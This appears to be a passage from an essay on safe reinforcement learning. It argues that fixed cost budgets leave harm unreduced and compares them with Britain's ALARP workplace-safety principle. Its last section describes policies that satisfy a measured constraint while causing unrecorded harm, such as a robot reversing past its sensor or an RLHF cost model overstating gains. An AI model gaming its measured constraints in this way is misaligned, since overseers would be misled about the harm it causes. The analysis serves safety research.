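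Another reply is that the limit is a benchmark setting, not a deployment decision. The papers that use 25 train simulated robots, and nobody gets hurt when a simulated robot enters a hazard zone. So the evidence for step 3 comes from research and doesn't show that working robots use the same limit. The risk is that a real project will use a software library's default limit because nobody changes it. By step 2, that default would then have consequences, whereas an unexamined upper limit in many other kinds of software might never be reached.

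The argument also fails when the budget does not bind, as with Walker2d in Tessler and colleagues' torque experiment, because the reward then determines the harm. It can also fail when training goes badly, as with the four-legged robot that ended at 3 per cent of its limit because it had hardly learned its task. A safety margin changes the result only slightly, because the cost then settles near d minus the margin, and d is still arbitrary.

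### Whether safety has a saturation point

The most serious defence is that a policy that uses its whole budget is as safe as one that uses none, if the budget is set at the saturation point that Ray and colleagues describe.

Under their own evaluation rules, however, if two agents both satisfy the constraint and earn the same return, the one with the lower average cost over training ranks higher. That difference would not matter if safety were really saturated below the limit.

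Saturation is plausible for some harms, such as wear on a motor, but not for injuries. Even a real saturation point would not justify a budget on the average. If a bumper can absorb four contacts per trip, the limit of four should apply to every trip, because a robot that averages four will often make more.

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes two kinds of limit then in force on workers' exposure to hazardous substances. For a substance with a known threshold of harm, regulators could set an occupational exposure standard, a level at which they judged the risk to workers' health to be minimal. Employers had to keep exposure to that level. For substances with no identifiable safe threshold, such as some carcinogens, regulators normally set a maximum exposure limit. Employers had to stay below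 this limit and also reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable.

A cost budget models every harm like a substance that is safe below some threshold. The second kind of limit is the better model for harms that have no safe threshold.

### Limits in British safety regulation

British workplace safety law applies the same principle. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three regions. An annual risk of death at work above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for most workers, and the limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE calls very low risks broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if employers keep them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

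HSE says that "these limits rarely bite". The limits come from the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the average worker's annual risk of a fatal accident is below 1 in 100,000, less than a hundredth of the 1 in 1,000 limit. At a site with 1,000 workers, the limit corresponds to one expected death a year, and the average risk to less than one a century. If a controller for that site were trained with the limit as its budget, and more risk meant more output, the multiplier would steer it towards one expected death a year.

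The definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. An employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, because a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

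In most cases inspectors compare an employer's precautions with established good practice instead of doing this calculation. Good practice applies whatever the estimated risk. If it requires a guard on a machine, the guard has to be in place even when the machine runs only briefly. A budget of 25 unsafe steps would allow the machine to run unguarded for 25 steps in every episode.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations), since withdrawn, set out the reasoning in more detail for major chemical sites. It told operators to ask what more they could do to reduce the risks, and why they had not done it. It also discussed a proportion factor, the number of pounds an operator should be willing to spend for each pound of benefit. In the tolerable region the factor is at least 1 and increases with the risk, and the guidance mentions a suggested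 maximum of 10. In the broadly acceptable region it is zero if the operator follows good practice, and above the limit it is effectively infinite.

Suppose a site has 100 workers, each with a 5 in 10,000 annual risk of death, and a new valve would lower this to 4 in 10,000. The valve would prevent 0.01 expected deaths per year. At the 2008 value of £1.65 million per death avoided, that is worth £16,500 a year. With a proportion factor of 5, the operator would have to install the valve unless it cost more than £82,500 a year. A budget of 1 in 1,000 would not require the valve at any price, because each worker's risk is already within the budget.

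ALARP is harder to automate than a budget. HSE says there is no simple formula for it and it does not mean zero risk. It also depends on inspectors and employers who can argue about particular measures, whom a training loop lacks. But the basic structure, a ceiling plus a duty to go lower where worthwhile, does not depend on those details. The framework has also lasted, and when HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors in 2025, it did not intend to change the principles.

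### Rewarding cost below the budget

The simplest way to give a policy a reason to go below its budget is to keep the constraint and add a fixed price v for each unit of cost:

maximise R(π) − vC(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The policy then trains with a total weight of v + λ on cost. For the delivery robot with a budget of 4, setting v = 2 changes nothing. With v = 2 and no budget, the robot would drive at speed 8, so the budget still binds. λ settles at 4 instead of 6, and the total weight is still 6. Contacts would fall below 4 only if v exceeded 6, the shadow price at the budget, so a modest v has no effect when the budget is tight.

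The proportion factor suggests a stronger version, in which the price rises with the harm. Let v be the damage that one contact does, in units of return, and let F(C) be the factor at a cost of C. Suppose that the designer regards up to 1 contact per trip as negligible and sets F to zero there. Above 1 contact, F rises in a straight line from 1 to 10 at the budget of 4, so

F(C) = 3C − 2.

The robot now stops speeding up when the return from one more contact, 10 − x, equals v(3x − 2). If v is 1, this happens at 3 contacts, with a return of 25.5. If v is 2, it happens at 2 contacts, with a return of 18. The budget is still a ceiling. If every reward doubled while v stayed at 1, the two sides would be equal at 4.4 contacts, but the multiplier would hold the robot to the budget of 4.

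The only change the training loop needs is to set the weight on cost to λ + vF(C), where C is the latest measured cost. This weight rises with the cost, so it also damps oscillation as proportional control does, provided the policy changes gradually.

This brings back a difficulty that budgets were meant to remove, since the designer has to express harm in units of return. A second approach avoids the conversion. After finding the best return R*(d) within the budget, the designer trains again to

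minimise C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ (1 − ε)R*(d),

where ε is the share of return that people are willing to give up for less harm. For the delivery robot with ε = 5 per cent, the required return is 30.4 and the contacts fall from 4 to about 3.7. That is a small gain, because the robot's frontier is steep at 4. On a flat frontier the gain could be very large. With a limit of 400, Hopper's standard update ended with a cost of 358, although a policy with the same return and 93 per cent less cost was available. The price of this approach is a second training run, and ε only makes sense if the return has a meaningful zero.

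### Harm that the cost signal misses

Everything so far assumes that the cost measures the harm. In practice, a budget limits what a sensor, a rule or a cost model records, and a policy trained to lower the recorded cost may cause harm that isn't recorded.

Safety Gym leaves some collisions out of its cost. In its Goal1 tasks, a fragile vase stands among the hazard zones, but hitting it adds no cost. Hitting the pillar in Push1 adds none either. A robot that swerved around a hazard zone and into the vase would improve its safety score. Ray and colleagues also counted at most one unit of cost per step, so a robot already in a hazard zone can hit a moving object at no extra cost.

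A budget on recorded contacts can increase the delivery robot's true number of contacts. Suppose that its contact sensor covers only the front bumper, and that it can also make deliveries in reverse. Reversing earns 1 less per unit of speed and causes two contacts per unit instead of one, because the robot sees poorly behind it, but the sensor records none of them. Without a budget, the robot has no reason to reverse and makes 10 contacts. With a budget of 4 recorded contacts, the best policy uses 4 units of speed forwards and 5 in reverse. The sensor records 4 contacts, but the robot makes 14. Tightening the budget to 2 raises the true number to 16.

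The multiplier is only an ambiguous warning. It settles at 1 instead of 6 because the robot can avoid a recorded contact by turning around, which loses little reward. A designer who read λ as the reward lost for each unit cut from the budget would conclude that safety requires giving up very little reward on this task, and might tighten the budget further.

This example rests on an assumption chosen to make the problem severe, and there is little direct evidence. Moskovitz and colleagues' walking robot met its height limit by moving on its knees. This shows that a policy can satisfy a measured constraint in an unintended way, but nobody counted the behaviour as harm. Peng and colleagues' language-model results are closer to direct evidence because they include an evaluator that was not used in training. On Alpaca-7B, the original Safe RLHF training reduced the share of harmful answers by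 83 per cent according to the cost model, but by only 36 per cent according to GPT-4. The two models scored mostly different prompts, which may explain some of the gap. Harm fell on both measures, so the results are evidence that a cost model can overstate an improvement, but not that training moved the harm elsewhere.

Ray and colleagues suggest learning the cost from human judgements. This may cover more kinds of harm, but the policy can still exploit errors in the learned cost.

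Safety Gym would allow a direct test because it can report a separate cost for each kind of object. A researcher could train robots on the hazard cost alone, with budgets of 50, 25 and 10, and record how often they hit vases per goal reached. If that rate rose as the budget fell, the tighter budget would be moving harm from the hazard zones to the vases.
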